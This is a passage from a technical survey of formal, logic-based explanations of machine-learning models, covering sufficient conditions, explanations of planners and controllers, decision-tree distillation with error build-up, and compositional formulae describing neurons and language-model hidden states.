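A solver or verifier needs the whole model. Liu and Lorini show that someone who knows only part of it may be unable to name any minimal condition. In their example, a program accepts or rejects conference papers according to four yes-or-no features: significance, originality, clarity and anonymity. An author knows only that the program accepts papers with all four, never rejects a paper for having an extra merit, and always rejects papers that are not anonymous.

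Suppose the program accepts this author's paper, which is original, significant and anonymous but not clear. If the program requires anonymity and either originality or clarity, then {original, anonymous} is a minimal condition. But the program might instead require anonymity and significance, and then {significant, anonymous} is minimal. No set is minimal under both rules. The author can be sure that the paper's three merits are sufficient together, but can't tell which of them was unnecessary. Rejections can be easier to explain. If a paper is rejected and is not anonymous, the author knows that the lack of anonymity alone is a minimal condition for rejection.

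Anchors (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) estimates sufficiency by sampling, so it works even when the explainer can query the model but cannot see inside it. It builds a rule by adding predicates that are true of the input. For each candidate rule, it draws random variations of the input that satisfy the rule and counts how often the model's output stays the same. It accepts a rule when this share, called the rule's precision, appears to be above a threshold such as 95%.

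An explanation that only has to hold in 95% of cases can omit the fact that matters most to the applicant. If 4% of applicants have a guarantor, the model refuses 96% of low-income applicants, so "low income" is accepted as the reason for a refusal. A solver would reject this rule by finding a low-income applicant with a guarantor whom the model approves. The true minimal condition also includes "no guarantor", and finding a guarantor is the quickest way for the applicant to get the loan.

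When the model is expressed in logic, a solver can check sampled rules for two faults. A rule is wrong if it has a counterexample, and redundant if it would still be sufficient without one of its literals. Sampling can miss rare counterexamples. If a rule fixes two of the 20 loan predicates, the other 18 have 262,144 settings. If the model gives a different output for only one of them, 1,000 random samples have about a 0.4% chance of including it. A redundant literal wrongly suggests that a fact mattered to the decision.

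### Conditions that hold with high probability

Some researchers define sufficiency in a way that allows exceptions. A set of literals is sufficient with probability δ if the model gives the same output on at least a share δ of the inputs that satisfy it, measured under a stated distribution. Koriche and Bounia's relevance score measures this share.

Explanations can be shorter if they are allowed a small chance of being wrong. Suppose a bank blocks a payment if any of ten independent warning signs is present, and each is present in 1% of payments. A strict explanation of why a payment went through must list the absence of all ten. If the explanation only has to hold with probability δ = 0.95, listing any five is enough, because the other five are all absent 95.1% of the time. But the shorter explanation leaves out five signs, any one of which would have blocked the payment.

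These conditions are also harder to compute. A solver can refute a strict condition with one counterexample, but to calculate a probability exactly, it has to add up the weight of all the inputs on which the output stays the same, and such counting problems are generally much harder. An explainer can instead estimate the probability from queries, but estimating a probability of 96% to within one percentage point takes about 1,500 queries.

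The one-pass procedure can fail too, because fixing an extra literal sometimes lowers the probability. For example, suppose all settings are equally likely, δ is 0.6, and the approved applicant has a high income, high debt and a guarantor. The model approves 62.5% of all applicants, so the empty condition qualifies. But if the explainer first tries dropping the guarantor, it finds that the model approves only 50% of applicants with a high income and high debt, so it puts the guarantor back. It then drops the other two literals and returns {c}. A second pass would fix this case, but in others the explainer can remove two literals only if it removes them together.

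### From single decisions to a global formula

Joining all of a model's minimal conditions for approval with OR gives a DNF that matches the model exactly. For the loan model, the conditions {c} and {a, b} give back the original rule. Cooper and colleagues prove that when every decision has a short explanation, the model has a DNF whose size is limited, however large the vocabulary. If every approval and every refusal has a sufficient condition with at most k literals, then some DNF with at most kᵏ ANDs, each with at most k literals, matches the model.

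The proof relies on every approval condition contradicting every refusal condition on some predicate, since otherwise one input could satisfy both. Each minimal approval condition with at most k literals therefore contains the negation of at least one literal from any given refusal condition. If that refusal condition also has at most k literals, one of these negations must appear in at least 1/k of the approval conditions.

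We keep only the approval conditions that contain this literal and repeat the argument with a refusal condition that is compatible with it. Each round keeps at least 1/k of the remaining conditions and adds one more literal that they all share. After k rounds, the remaining conditions share k literals, which is the most a condition can have, so only one can be left and there were at most kᵏ at the start. If the shared literals become sufficient for approval before the last round, only one minimal condition can contain them, and the bound still holds.

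The limit is four ANDs for k = 2, 27 for k = 3 and 3,125 for k = 5. Cooper and colleagues show that some models need the full number. For k = 2, one such model is (a OR b) AND (c OR d), whose DNF has four ANDs. The version for k = 5 joins five ORs of five different predicates each, and has 25 literals in that form but 15,625 as a DNF. If every decision has a short explanation, the model is therefore guaranteed to have a global formula whose size does not depend on the vocabulary, but a reader might still find it far too long.

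The theorem also requires a short condition for every decision. Decision trees with at most k levels of tests meet this requirement, and so do majority votes among 2k − 1 predicates, since k votes on the winning side are always enough. Linear classifiers, random forests and neural networks may need a number of literals proportional to the number of features. The theorem gives no useful limit for the digit networks above, whose conditions contain more than 100 pixels.

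When the conditions are long, researchers can use them to learn approximate global rules. *From Abductive Explanations to Global Logical Rules for Node Classification in SGCs* (Cavalcante and Rocha, 2026) does this for a classifier that predicts a document's subject from its own words and those of documents up to two citation links away. Each subject's score is a weighted sum of words, so the explainer can easily calculate the worst case without a solver. For each rival subject, it deletes every word outside the condition that favours the predicted subject and leaves those that favour the rival. If the predicted subject still scores at least as high as each rival, the condition is sufficient. This guarantee covers deleting words but not adding new ones.

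Cavalcante and Rocha found a minimal condition for each document by dropping and testing words one at a time. On Cora, a network of 2,708 documents, the median condition had 32 entries and the longest had 2,426. On PubMed, which has 19,717 documents, the median was 292 and the longest was 45,288. They then defined predicates of the form "this word appears in the condition through a document one link away", and trained a decision tree on them to reproduce the classifier's predictions. Each path through the tree is a rule. They compared the results with LogicXGNN, an earlier program that also extracts rules from graph classifiers:

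| Network | Fidelity, Cavalcante and Rocha | Rules | Fidelity, LogicXGNN | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 90.7% | 77 | 78.6% | 318 |
| Citeseer | 83.5% | 72 | 76.6% | 445 |
| PubMed | 99.9% | 31 | 69.7% | 153 |

The Cora rules have about eight literals each, roughly 620 in total, and the PubMed rules have about 130 literals in total. Both sets are much smaller than a list of separate conditions for every document would be.

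The fidelity scores are less impressive than they look, because the predicates depend on the classifier's own answer. The explainer must run the classifier and explain its prediction before it can determine whether a word belongs to a document's sufficient condition. A word stays in the condition only if it favours the predicted subject over some rival, so its presence gives a clue to the prediction. A fidelity of 99.9% therefore shows that the rules summarise the individual explanations well, but not that a reader could use them to predict the classifier's output from the words alone. Cavalcante and Rocha also note that the global rules, unlike the conditions for single documents, have not been proved sufficient.

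### Tests with known formulae

Explanations of real models are hard to grade because nobody knows the right answer. In *Evaluation of Black-Box XAI Approaches for Predictors of Values of Boolean Formulae*, Armoni-Friedmann, Chockler and Kelly (2025) avoided this problem by generating random formulae with three to ten variables and training neural networks to reproduce them perfectly. They then tested methods that give each variable an importance score.

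They used a variable's degree of responsibility as the correct score. This is 1/(m + 1), where m is the smallest number of other variables that must change before this one becomes decisive. A variable that can never become decisive scores 0. In the loan example, the applicant has a high income, low debt and a guarantor. Each of these becomes decisive only after the applicant loses one of the others, so a, b and c each score 1/2. These scores are correct by the definition, but they do not show that the guarantor is enough alone while the income and low debt are enough only together.

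Armoni-Friedmann and colleagues measured the gap between each method's scores and the correct ones with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for a perfect match. These are the averages for formulae with ten variables:

| Method | AND and OR only | NOT and XOR also allowed |
|---|---|---|
| B-ReX | 0.046 | 0.072 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.075 | 0.105 |
| Shapley values | 0.175 | 0.269 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.206 | 0.303 |

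XOR is true when exactly one of its two variables is true. Shapley values divide the output among the variables according to their average contributions, and KernelSHAP estimates them from samples. With XOR, a variable can raise the output in one context and lower it in another, so its average contribution is a poor guide to its role. The comparison favours B-ReX, however, because Armoni-Friedmann and colleagues designed it to estimate responsibility, while the other methods measure different quantities. They generated only ten formulae of each size and did not test any method that produces rules, such as Anchors.

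Delaunay (2026), in *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, gave rules to language models that return probabilities for a fixed set of answers instead of writing text. The models read routine clinical notes along with an instruction such as "if the note mentions the code word 'saffron', classify it as immediate". Other instructions applied when the note mentioned either of two code words, any of three, or both of two. For each model and rule type, Delaunay explained up to six cases where the model had followed the instruction, and checked whether the explanations identified the code words as the most important words.

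All the methods found a single code word almost every time. When the rule required both of two words, their precision was 96 to 97%. Rules with OR were harder. The simplest method removes one word at a time and records how far the probability falls. When two code words are present and either is enough, removing one hardly changes the probability because the other is still there. This method's precision fell to 64% with two code words and 66% with three. LIME, which removes words in combination but gives most weight to versions close to the original note, had a precision of 74% and 49%. The Shapley methods, which also remove words in combination but weight the results differently, stayed between 97% and 99%.

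Finding the right words still does not reveal the rule. A Shapley method gives two code words equal credit whether the rule joins them with AND or OR. Delaunay distinguishes the two cases with four queries, which measure the model's probability v of answering "immediate" with both words, with each word alone and with neither:

v(both) − v(first only) − v(second only) + v(neither)

For a perfect OR, this is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1, and for a perfect AND it is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1. The sign was correct in 98 to 100% of cases. The four queries are the truth table of a formula with two predicates, so once an explainer has found the relevant words, it can recover the logic between them with few queries.

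The models do not always follow the planted instruction. On notes containing a word such as "velvetwood", which includes the code word "velvet", they gave the correct answer only 28 to 31% of the time. A faithful explanation would have to reproduce those mistakes.

Delaunay also tested whether knowing the logic helps an observer predict a model's decisions. Four language models saw explanations of another model and predicted its answers on new notes. Ten of these notes contained only one of the two words that an AND rule required. With importance scores alone, none of the four observers got more than one of these ten right. When the explanations also included the signs of the interactions between words, one observer got all ten right, another got nine, and the other two still got only one each.

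## Explaining planners and controllers

A passenger might ask why a taxi avoided the bridge, which was one result of a long search through possible routes. Someone who works beside a robot might ask a broader question, such as when the robot will take a certain action. Both kinds of question can be answered with formulae, but a controller's actions affect which situations come next, so small errors in a formula can grow.

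### What a planner's log leaves out

Jha and colleagues use A*, a common route-finding algorithm, as their main example. A* keeps a queue of places to explore. For each place, it adds the cost of the best known path from the start to an estimate of the remaining cost, such as the straight-line distance to the goal. It repeatedly takes the place with the lowest total from the queue and adds that place's neighbours. It stops when the goal has the lowest total, or when the queue is empty, which means no route exists.

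In the example, A* plans a route across a 50-by-50 grid, from the lower right corner to the upper left. A user asks about X, Y and Z, three cells that are not on the route. Y entered the queue, and the log shows that A* rejected it because of its cost. X and Z never entered the queue, so the log has no entry for either. Obstacles cut Z off completely, while X is reachable but would have increased the route's cost. A cell enters the queue only after A* explores one of its neighbours, and A* found its route before exploring any of X's neighbours.

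A* saves time by not computing facts it does not need, so even a more detailed log would not contain them. The user can get them only by running A* again. With X as the goal, for example, A* finds a path and its cost, but with Z as the goal it empties the queue without finding a path. Jha and colleagues instead change the obstacles on the map and observe how the route changes.

### The route-planner tests

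Their vocabulary has 177 predicates, each of which is true if a particular cell contains an obstacle. Each question names a line of cells near X, Y or Z and asks why the route uses none of them. They set the confidence at 90% and ran both of their search algorithms, binary search and the random walk, on each question:

| Cells in the question | Answer: obstacles at | Binary search | Random walk |
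|---|---|---|---|
| Near Z: (25, 40) to (50, 40) | (42, 32) and (37, 32) | 48 runs, 2 min 4 s | 65 runs, 2 min 56 s |
| Near X: (0, 44) to (20, 44) | (2, 17) and (2, 18) | 57 runs, 2 min 44 s | 38 runs, 2 min 18 s |
| Near Y: (0, 5) to (5, 5) | (4, 17) and (4, 18) | 45 runs, 1 min 48 s | 37 runs, 1 min 15 s |

These are very few runs compared with the 1.9 × 10⁵³ possible combinations of the 177 obstacles. Even someone who knew that exactly two obstacles mattered would have more than 15,000 pairs to consider.

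Each answer is a sufficient explanation, so the route should avoid the named cells whenever both obstacles are present. The 90% confidence is a weak guarantee of this, because every map that lacks at least one of the obstacles counts as consistent with the answer. Three quarters of random maps lack at least one, so an answer qualifies even if the route enters the named cells on 40% of the maps that contain both. Jha and colleagues also do not report how often the route avoids these cells on maps without the two obstacles, and the obstacles explain little if it nearly always does.

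The small number of runs also limits what the binary search could find. With five relevant obstacles, the final batch of random maps alone would take 74 runs, so the tests must have assumed four or fewer. But if a wall of twelve obstacles closes off an area only when it is complete, all twelve are relevant, and on average one random map in 4,096 contains them all.

The answers also do not settle the original puzzle, because the user gets a pair of obstacles for both the unreachable Z and the merely costly X. A formula could distinguish the two cases only if the vocabulary included a predicate such as "a path to this cell exists".

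### The four-robot test

In the second test, four robots must each reach one of four areas. Robot 1 starts with area 1 as its goal, robot 2 with area 2, and so on, but they may swap goals when doors open or close. In the simulation, two pairs of robots swap because of closed doors and keep their new goals after the doors reopen. With four doors and 24 time steps, there are 96 possible statements of the form "this door is closed at this step", and 7.9 × 10²⁸ possible sequences of door events.

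Jha and colleagues used only binary search here. For the question "why did robot 1 end up in area 2?", they started from the actual door events and a sequence with none. After seven runs and 0.76 seconds, the answer was that the bottom door was closed at step 3. For "why did robot 3 not end up in area 3?", the answer after six runs was that the top door was closed at step 4.

These doors do not match the paper's description of the simulation, in which robots 1 and 2 swap because the top door closes, and robots 3 and 4 swap because the bottom door is closed. The paper does not mention the difference, and the labels may be reversed in one place. A user could check by running the protocol with only one of the doors closing.

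If the protocol is deterministic, the search proves that the closing mattered for one set of other door events. It is much weaker evidence that the closing is sufficient regardless of the other door events. Even if all seven runs had been random tests that gave the same result, the closing could still fail to cause the swap in about a third of sequences (at 95% confidence).

The choice of starting inputs also affects the answer. If two closings occurred and either would have caused the swap, the search reports only one of them. Jha and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot yet give several valid answers to one question. It also does not cover noisy controllers, such as a robot that only sometimes swaps goals under the same door events.

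### Summarising a policy

A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every state a controller can be in. In *Improving Robot Controller Transparency Through Autonomous Policy Explanation*, Hayes and Shah (2017) presented a system that describes a robot's policy and answers general and specific questions about it. They applied it to controllers written as conditional logic and to controllers that used tables or neural networks to learn by trial and error (reinforcement learning). The descriptions helped non-experts diagnose faults.

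To summarise when a robot takes an action, the explainer records the robot's states, collects those in which it took the action, and describes each one with predicates. Joining these descriptions with OR gives a long formula, which the explainer then minimises as it would any other truth table. For example, suppose a warehouse robot recharges in three kinds of state:

- low battery, carrying a parcel, dock free
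- low battery, no parcel, dock free
- battery charged, no parcel, dock free

The full description has nine literals. The shortest equivalent formula has three: dock free AND (low battery OR NOT carrying a parcel). To explain why the robot is not recharging now, the explainer reports which part of the formula is false.

The summary can be wrong about states the robot never entered during recording. If the records omit the first state in the list, the shortest formula becomes "dock free AND NOT carrying a parcel". It fits every record but wrongly predicts that a robot with a low battery and a parcel will pass a free dock.

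In *Boolean Decision Rules for Reinforcement Learning Policy Summarisation*, McCarthy, Nair and colleagues (2022) summarised how a neural network moves through a grid containing lava. They had to design the predicates by hand to get simple, general rules. They suggest that developers could use such rules to debug an agent or to forbid certain actions.

Rules that summarise an agent's behaviour well may still work poorly as a controller. *Synthesising Reinforcement Learning Policies through Set-Valued Inductive Rule Learning*, a 2021 paper, recorded 50 episodes of a trained agent playing a Mario game and extracted ten rules, which readers apply in order. The rules describe the agent's behaviour at a high level, but an agent that follows them scores poorly.

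### Replacing a controller with a small tree

Some researchers instead look for a readable controller that performs well enough to replace the original. This is usually a decision tree, which is easy to read as a set of formulae. Each path from the root to a leaf is an AND of the tests along it, and the formula for an action is the OR of the paths that end in that action.

*dtControl2+ε* (Kinská, Křetínský and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that builds such trees with a guarantee on their performance. The tool needs a model of the environment with a finite number of states and known probabilities for the outcomes of each action. It computes the best possible value V, such as the highest achievable probability of reaching a goal, and returns a tree whose value differs from V by at most ε, a tolerance the user sets.

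In one example, a robot on a hillside has to reach a repair site without hitting obstacles, and each move has a 10% chance of sliding it south instead. An earlier version of the tool represents the best controller as a 33-node tree. Leaving out decisions that cannot affect the result reduces this to 21 nodes. With ε = 0.001, five nodes are enough for a rule in which the robot goes up to the top edge, then right to the side edge, then down. This rule is slightly worse than the best controller because the robot might slide into an obstacle on the way up.

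The tool leaves out states that the controller never reaches and states where every choice is equally good. It can also leave out a state if the chances of success under the best and worst behaviour from there differ by less than ε. The losses from leaving out many such states do not add up, because the worst case for the first one reached already includes bad choices in all the later ones.

The tool then prunes the tree. It takes each test whose branches both end in an action, replaces the test with a single action, and uses a program called a model checker to calculate the new tree's value. It keeps the least harmful replacement and repeats this until any further replacement would worsen the value by more than ε.

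| Task | Nodes, earlier version | Nodes, new version |
|---|---|---|
| Robot on a hillside | 33 | 21 with no loss, 5 with ε = 0.001 |
| Two stations sharing a network cable | 125 | 5 with ε = 0.000001, 3 with ε = 0.01 |
| Five processes sharing a resource | 171,373 | 1 |
| Ten processes passing tokens | 1,317 | none needed |

Across 38 standard test problems, Kinská and colleagues obtained trees of at most 15 nodes for 15 problems with no loss and for 30 with ε = 0.01. For 18 problems, a single node was enough at ε = 0.01, which means the controller can take the same action whenever it is available and otherwise choose at random.

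This guarantee covers only performance, so a small tree may meet it while choosing differently from the original controller in most states. In the token problem, every way of scheduling the processes succeeds, so the tool returns no rule. That result is useful for understanding the task, but it does not explain why a particular controller activated one process before another.

The tolerance ε should also be chosen carefully in safety problems. If the best controller fails 0.1% of the time, ε = 0.01 allows a tree that fails 1.1% of the time, or eleven times as often.

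Without a model of the environment, the explainer can test a decision tree's performance by running it. In *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, Ringer and Tokic (2026) try one simplification at a time, run the simplified policy, and keep the change only if a statistical test indicates that performance has not dropped by more than a set margin.

Some differences show up only in how a system moves. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* (2026) replaces a neural network that balances a pole with a tree that can apply only a fixed set of forces. Unlike the network, the tree does not hold the pole exactly upright, so the paper also measures how far the pole leans and how often the force changes direction.

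### How disagreements build up

Suppose a formula gives the same action as a controller on 99% of steps, and a run has 100 steps. If disagreements at different steps are independent, the chance that the two agree throughout the run is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. To raise this to 90%, they would have to agree on about 99.9% of steps.

Disagreements between the formula and the controller are rarely independent. If the two agree on an average of 99% of steps in 100-step runs, the share of runs without any disagreement could be 0%, if every run has exactly one, or 99%, if all the disagreements fall in one run out of a hundred. A per-step score cannot distinguish these cases, so an explainer should also report the share of runs without any disagreement.

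These calculations assume that the controller chooses every action and the formula only predicts it, so a wrong prediction does not affect the next state. If the formula replaces the controller, or a user applies it repeatedly to predict where a robot will end up, one wrong action can lead to a state that the controller would never have entered. Nobody has fitted or tested the formula on such states.

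In the worst case, the formula never recovers from its first mistake. With a 1% chance of a first mistake at each step, a run of 100 steps then has an average of 37 wrong actions, rather than the one expected from 99% fidelity. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) proves a general limit on this effect. If an imitator disagrees with an expert on a share ε of the states the expert visits, and each step costs at most 1, the imitator's total cost over T steps exceeds the expert's by at most T²ε. The limit grows with T² because a mistake can happen at any of the T steps and can affect up to T steps. For 99% fidelity and 100 steps, the limit is 100, which is also the highest possible total cost, so the fidelity score alone doesn't guarantee a lower cost.

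*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives a tighter limit for tasks where mistakes are easy to correct. Let u be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over afterwards. The extra cost is then at most uTε. With u = 3, the extra cost in the example above is at most 3 instead of 100. But ε must now be the share of states reached by the imitator itself in which it disagrees with the expert.

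Their algorithm, DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), is designed to reduce this error. It first fits an imitator to the expert's own runs. In each later round, it runs the latest imitator, records what the expert would have done in each state the imitator reached, adds these answers to the data, and fits a new imitator to all of it. After enough rounds, at least one imitator's error on the states it reaches itself is close to the lowest error that any allowed imitator could achieve on the collected data. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*, published in August 2026, still describes DAgger as a standard remedy.

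DAgger suits explainers well because the "expert" is a model they can query as often as they like. But they need a simulator or a safe place to run the formula. More data also cannot correct errors caused by limits on the formula's length or vocabulary, since DAgger only approaches the best formula within those limits.

Missing information can have the same effect. In *To Distill or Decide?*, Song, Rohatgi and colleagues (2025) trained imitators that see only recent camera images to copy controllers that see the full state of a simulated walking robot and its environment. Their theory shows that random events in the environment can leave an error that no amount of training removes. In their experiments, imitation became less competitive with ordinary reinforcement learning as they added noise to the robots' motors. Training the original controller with extra noise sometimes made it easier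 to imitate. A formula has a similar problem when its vocabulary lacks facts that the controller uses.

The build-up of errors can be worse for controllers that set continuous quantities, such as forces. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, a 2025 paper, notes that errors are usually milder when states and actions are discrete. It cites a proof that when states and actions are continuous, errors can grow exponentially with the length of the run, whatever learning procedure the imitator uses.

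The worst case can be far from what actually happens, as a test with simulated drones shows. In *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, Farooq and Iqbal (2026) trained neural networks to steer five drones towards three targets on a 20-by-20 grid, then fitted a decision tree to each drone's network. The trees agreed with the networks on 97.9% of steps. At that rate, a drone's tree and network would disagree about four times in a 200-step run, and if disagreements were independent, only 1.4% of runs that long would have no disagreements.

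Farooq and Iqbal used a model checker to estimate how often drones controlled by the trees would fail, and compared the results with 10,000 simulated runs of the networks:

| Outcome | Trees | Networks |
|---|---|---|
| Any collision | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| Drones always keep a safe distance | 97.2% | 97.8% |
| Drones reach all three targets | 43.8% | 48.2% |

Farooq and Iqbal's worst-case formula adds 200 × 0.021 = 4.2 to the trees' collision probability, so it places no useful limit on the networks' probability, which cannot exceed 1. In simulation, the two probabilities differed by 0.1 percentage points, largely because only 7% of the disagreements between the trees and the networks occurred when drones were close to colliding. In contrast, 68% occurred in crowded areas, where they affected the teamwork needed to reach all the targets. The simulations covered only drones that start at random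 positions, and Farooq and Iqbal warn that clustered or deliberately difficult starts could give different results.

The trees are also far too large to read. Each has about 1,800 tests at a maximum depth of 15. Raising the maximum depth to 20 increases the number of tests to 4,200, but fidelity still reaches only 98.3%. Limiting the depth to 10 lowers fidelity to 91.2%. For human auditors, Farooq and Iqbal suggest extracting the parts of the tree that lead to collision-prone situations. Each part has 8 to 15 nodes.

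## Formulae over the internal activations of neural networks

A formula can also describe a part of a neural network instead of its output. A network passes each input through a series of layers made of small units called neurons, and every neuron computes a number, its activation. Suppose the loan model (a AND b) OR c is a network in which one neuron is active exactly when the applicant has a guarantor, c. Three formulas then involve this neuron:

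- The neuron is active when c is true.
- The network approves the loan when (a AND b) OR c is true.
- Switching the neuron off changes the decision when c AND NOT (a AND b) is true, because applicants with a high income and low debt get the loan anyway.

Researchers test such formulae by comparing a neuron's activity with labelled examples, predicting the network's outputs, or changing the neuron and running the network again.

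### Matching a neuron to a formula

In *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, Mu and Andreas (2020) looked for formulas that describe when a neuron is active. They mainly studied a network that recognises scenes, such as bathrooms and swimming holes. They examined the 512 neurons of a late layer, each of which has a separate activation for every region of an image. They took the predicates from a data set of images whose pixels are labelled with 1,105 concepts, including objects, parts of objects, colours and scenes.

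An activation is a number, so it first has to become true or false. Mu and Andreas counted a neuron as active on the 0.5% of all pixels where its activation was highest. They then scored each formula by its intersection over union (IoU):

IoU = (pixels where the neuron is active and the formula is true) / (pixels where at least one of the two holds)

An IoU of 1 means a perfect match and 0 means no overlap. Ordinary fidelity would not work here because a formula that is never true agrees with the neuron on 99.5% of pixels, even though its IoU is 0.

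The beam search starts with single concepts and keeps the ten that score best. It then extends each of these with every other concept, using AND, OR and NOT, keeps the ten best results, and repeats. For one neuron, it found the formula "(water OR river) AND NOT blue".

Longer formulas matched neuron activations better. The mean intersection over union (IoU) was 0.059 with one concept and 0.099 with up to ten. One neuron's best single concept was "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. That label was misleading, because the neuron's ten-concept formula, with an IoU of 0.17, lists many kinds of sports fields and courts but excludes football fields.

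Mu and Andreas inspected 128 randomly chosen neurons and judged that 69% had learned a meaningful combination of concepts. The other 31% responded to at least some unrelated things. In 28 of the 88 meaningful cases, the words in the formula seemed unrelated, although the images that activated the neuron had something in common. For example, "cradle OR bus OR fire escape" describes a neuron that detects vertical rails. The data set has no label for vertical rails, so the search joined three things that have them.

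An IoU of 0.1 is still a weak match. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco, 2023) measured the overlap in both directions for three-concept formulas. On average, the formula was true on 15% of the pixels where the neuron was active, and the neuron was active on 18% of the pixels where the formula was true. Such a formula describes something the neuron responds to, but it predicts poorly where the neuron will be active.

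They also object that the top 0.5% of activations is a small part of what a neuron does. They divided each neuron's activations into five ranges and fitted a formula to each range. Across all five ranges, about 85% of the neurons they inspected responded to unrelated concepts, compared with 31% in the earlier study. Both figures depend on the researchers' own judgement of which concepts are related.

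Their results also show that a higher IoU does not always mean a better explanation. The lowest range of activations had the highest mean IoU, 0.27, compared with 0.09 for the highest range. But the formulas for the lowest range were mostly lists of colours, such as "black OR blue OR grey", and the search produced similar formulas for untrained networks, whose activations are random. A broad formula overlaps a good deal with any large region. Allowing longer formulas can also raise the best IoU but never lower it, because the search can still choose the best shorter formula. Running the same search on an untrained network shows how much of a score comes from the method itself.

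### Finding the best match

Beam search can discard a partial formula that would have led to the best one. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2026) presents a search that avoids this. For every partial formula, it calculates upper and lower limits on the IoU that the formula and its extensions could reach. For example, if "water" covers 300 of a neuron's active pixels and "river" covers 100, then "water OR river" covers between 300 and 400. The search works on the most promising partial formula first and discards any whose upper limit is below a score that another is certain to reach. When no partial formulas are left, the best formula found is guaranteed to be optimal. The guarantee covers formulas that use each concept once, add one concept at a time and join them with AND, OR or AND NOT.

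With 1,198 concepts whose labels often overlap, this took 96 minutes per neuron, about as long as the original beam search. In the same setting, beam search missed the best formula for 9% of neurons in a ResNet, the type of image network that Mu and Andreas studied. The figures were 23% for an AlexNet and 39% for a DenseNet, two other image networks.

The formulas that beam search missed were only slightly better. Where the two searches disagreed, the mean IoU rose from 0.073 to 0.077 for the ResNet and from 0.039 to 0.041 for the DenseNet. That leaves many of the DenseNet neurons close to 0.04, the IoU below which La Rosa and Gilpin treat a neuron as uninterpretable. In 27% of the DenseNet disagreements, the two formulas had the same IoU and differed only in how they connected the concepts. The low scores must therefore come mainly from the available concepts, the limit on length or the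 neurons themselves, rather than from beam search.

Formulae with similar scores can differ in meaning. For one neuron, beam search found "(table OR sink) AND white", with an IoU of 0.036, while the best formula was "(white AND table) OR sink", with 0.040. The first requires sinks to be white and the second does not. For another neuron, beam search found "(ball pit OR flower) AND NOT dining room". No image in the data has a ball pit in a dining room, so the data cannot show whether the neuron would ignore one. The guaranteed search returned "(flower AND NOT dining room) OR ball pit". This formula scores the same but applies the exception only to flowers, which do appear in dining rooms.

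Better concepts may help more than better searches. In *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (2025), a model rather than a person labels the pixels, and users can add or remove concepts after seeing the first formulas. Someone who noticed the vertical rails could add them as a concept. Any mistakes the model makes in labelling would then affect the formula.

### Testing a neuron's formula on new inputs

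A neuron's formula should help someone predict how the network will respond to a new input. Mu and Andreas tested this on their image network and on a language network that decides whether a second sentence follows from a first, contradicts it or does neither. In the language network, one neuron was active mostly when the second sentence contained the word "nobody", and its formula had an IoU of 0.465.

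The sentence "the ladies are cooking" follows from "three women prepare a meal in a kitchen". Mu and Andreas changed it to "nobody but the ladies are cooking", which neither follows from the kitchen sentence nor contradicts it. The network classified the pair as a contradiction, as they had expected from the neuron's formula. In the image network, the neuron for water that is not blue supports the classification "swimming hole". When they coloured the water blue, the classification changed to "grotto", and several other networks made the same error.

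These examples are hand-picked, and they do not isolate the effect of one neuron because editing an input changes many neurons at once. Mu and Andreas warn against treating the formulas as causal proof. They add that a network may contain a concept even if no neuron's formula mentions it.

Mu and Andreas's image network was more accurate on inputs that activated neurons that closely matched their formulae (a correlation of 0.31), while their language network was less accurate on such inputs (−0.60). They suggest that simple word rules are too crude for judging sentence pairs, so a neuron that closely follows one probably implements a faulty shortcut.

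Kopf, Bommer and colleagues (2024) automated this kind of test for images in *CoSy*. An image generator draws pictures of what the explanation describes, and the program measures how often the neuron responds more strongly to one of these than to an ordinary control picture. A score of 0.5 is chance. To check the method, they used output neurons of a ResNet, whose correct descriptions are known. Correct descriptions scored 0.98 on average and random ones 0.47. A high score shows that the neuron responds to what the formula describes, but it may respond to other things too.

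### How J-Miner reads predicates from a language model

Knowing when single neurons are active does not explain how a network reaches a decision. *J-Miner* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reads many predicates from inside a language model and combines a few of them into a rule for the model's output. The models were small language models fine-tuned for one classification task, such as detecting spam or toxic comments. The main one was Qwen3.5-0.8B.

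A language model splits a text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each layer it computes a list of numbers for every token, called a hidden state. J-Miner translates each hidden state h into words with a method called the Jacobian lens:

scores = U × Norm(J × h)

The matrix J estimates how small changes at that layer affect the final layer, averaged over 1,000 Wikipedia passages. Norm is the model's rescaling step, and U is the matrix the model uses to turn its final hidden state into a score for every token in its vocabulary. The result shows which words the hidden state would make the model more likely to produce.

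J-Miner keeps the three highest-scoring words for each token of the text at each of the last ten layers. The predicate "worse" is true of a text if "worse" is among the top three for any token at any of these layers. The program excludes words that name the answer, such as "toxic" in the toxicity task.

The predicates' names are easy to misread, because a predicate can be true when its name does not appear in the text. For the sentence "the 1st twilight is soooo bad", the predicate "amazing" is true because the lens finds that word in the hidden states for "soooo". Over six tasks, the text contained the predicate's name in only about 10% of the cases where the predicate was true. Similarly, NOT worse means only that "worse" did not reach the top three.

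### Ranking the predicates and fitting the rules

J-Miner drops predicates that are true of fewer than 3% of texts, which leaves between 521 and 6,550 per task. It ranks the rest by how differently they behave in the classifier's two output classes:

gap = |share of "yes" texts where the predicate is true − share of "no" texts where it is true|

Suppose "click" is true of 80% of the messages that the classifier labels spam and 10% of the others, a gap of 0.7. The rule "spam if click" matches the classifier on 80% of the first group and 90% of the second, an average of 85%. In general, the best rule using a single predicate has a fidelity, averaged over the two classes, of ½ + ½ × gap, so ranking predicates by gap puts the best single predicate first.

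The ranking cannot detect predicates that matter only in combination, as in parity, and several of the top-ranked predicates may carry the same information. In a test with two predicates, however, the two highest-ranked ones gave a mean fidelity of 81.1%, close to the 82.1% for the best pair that an exhaustive search found.

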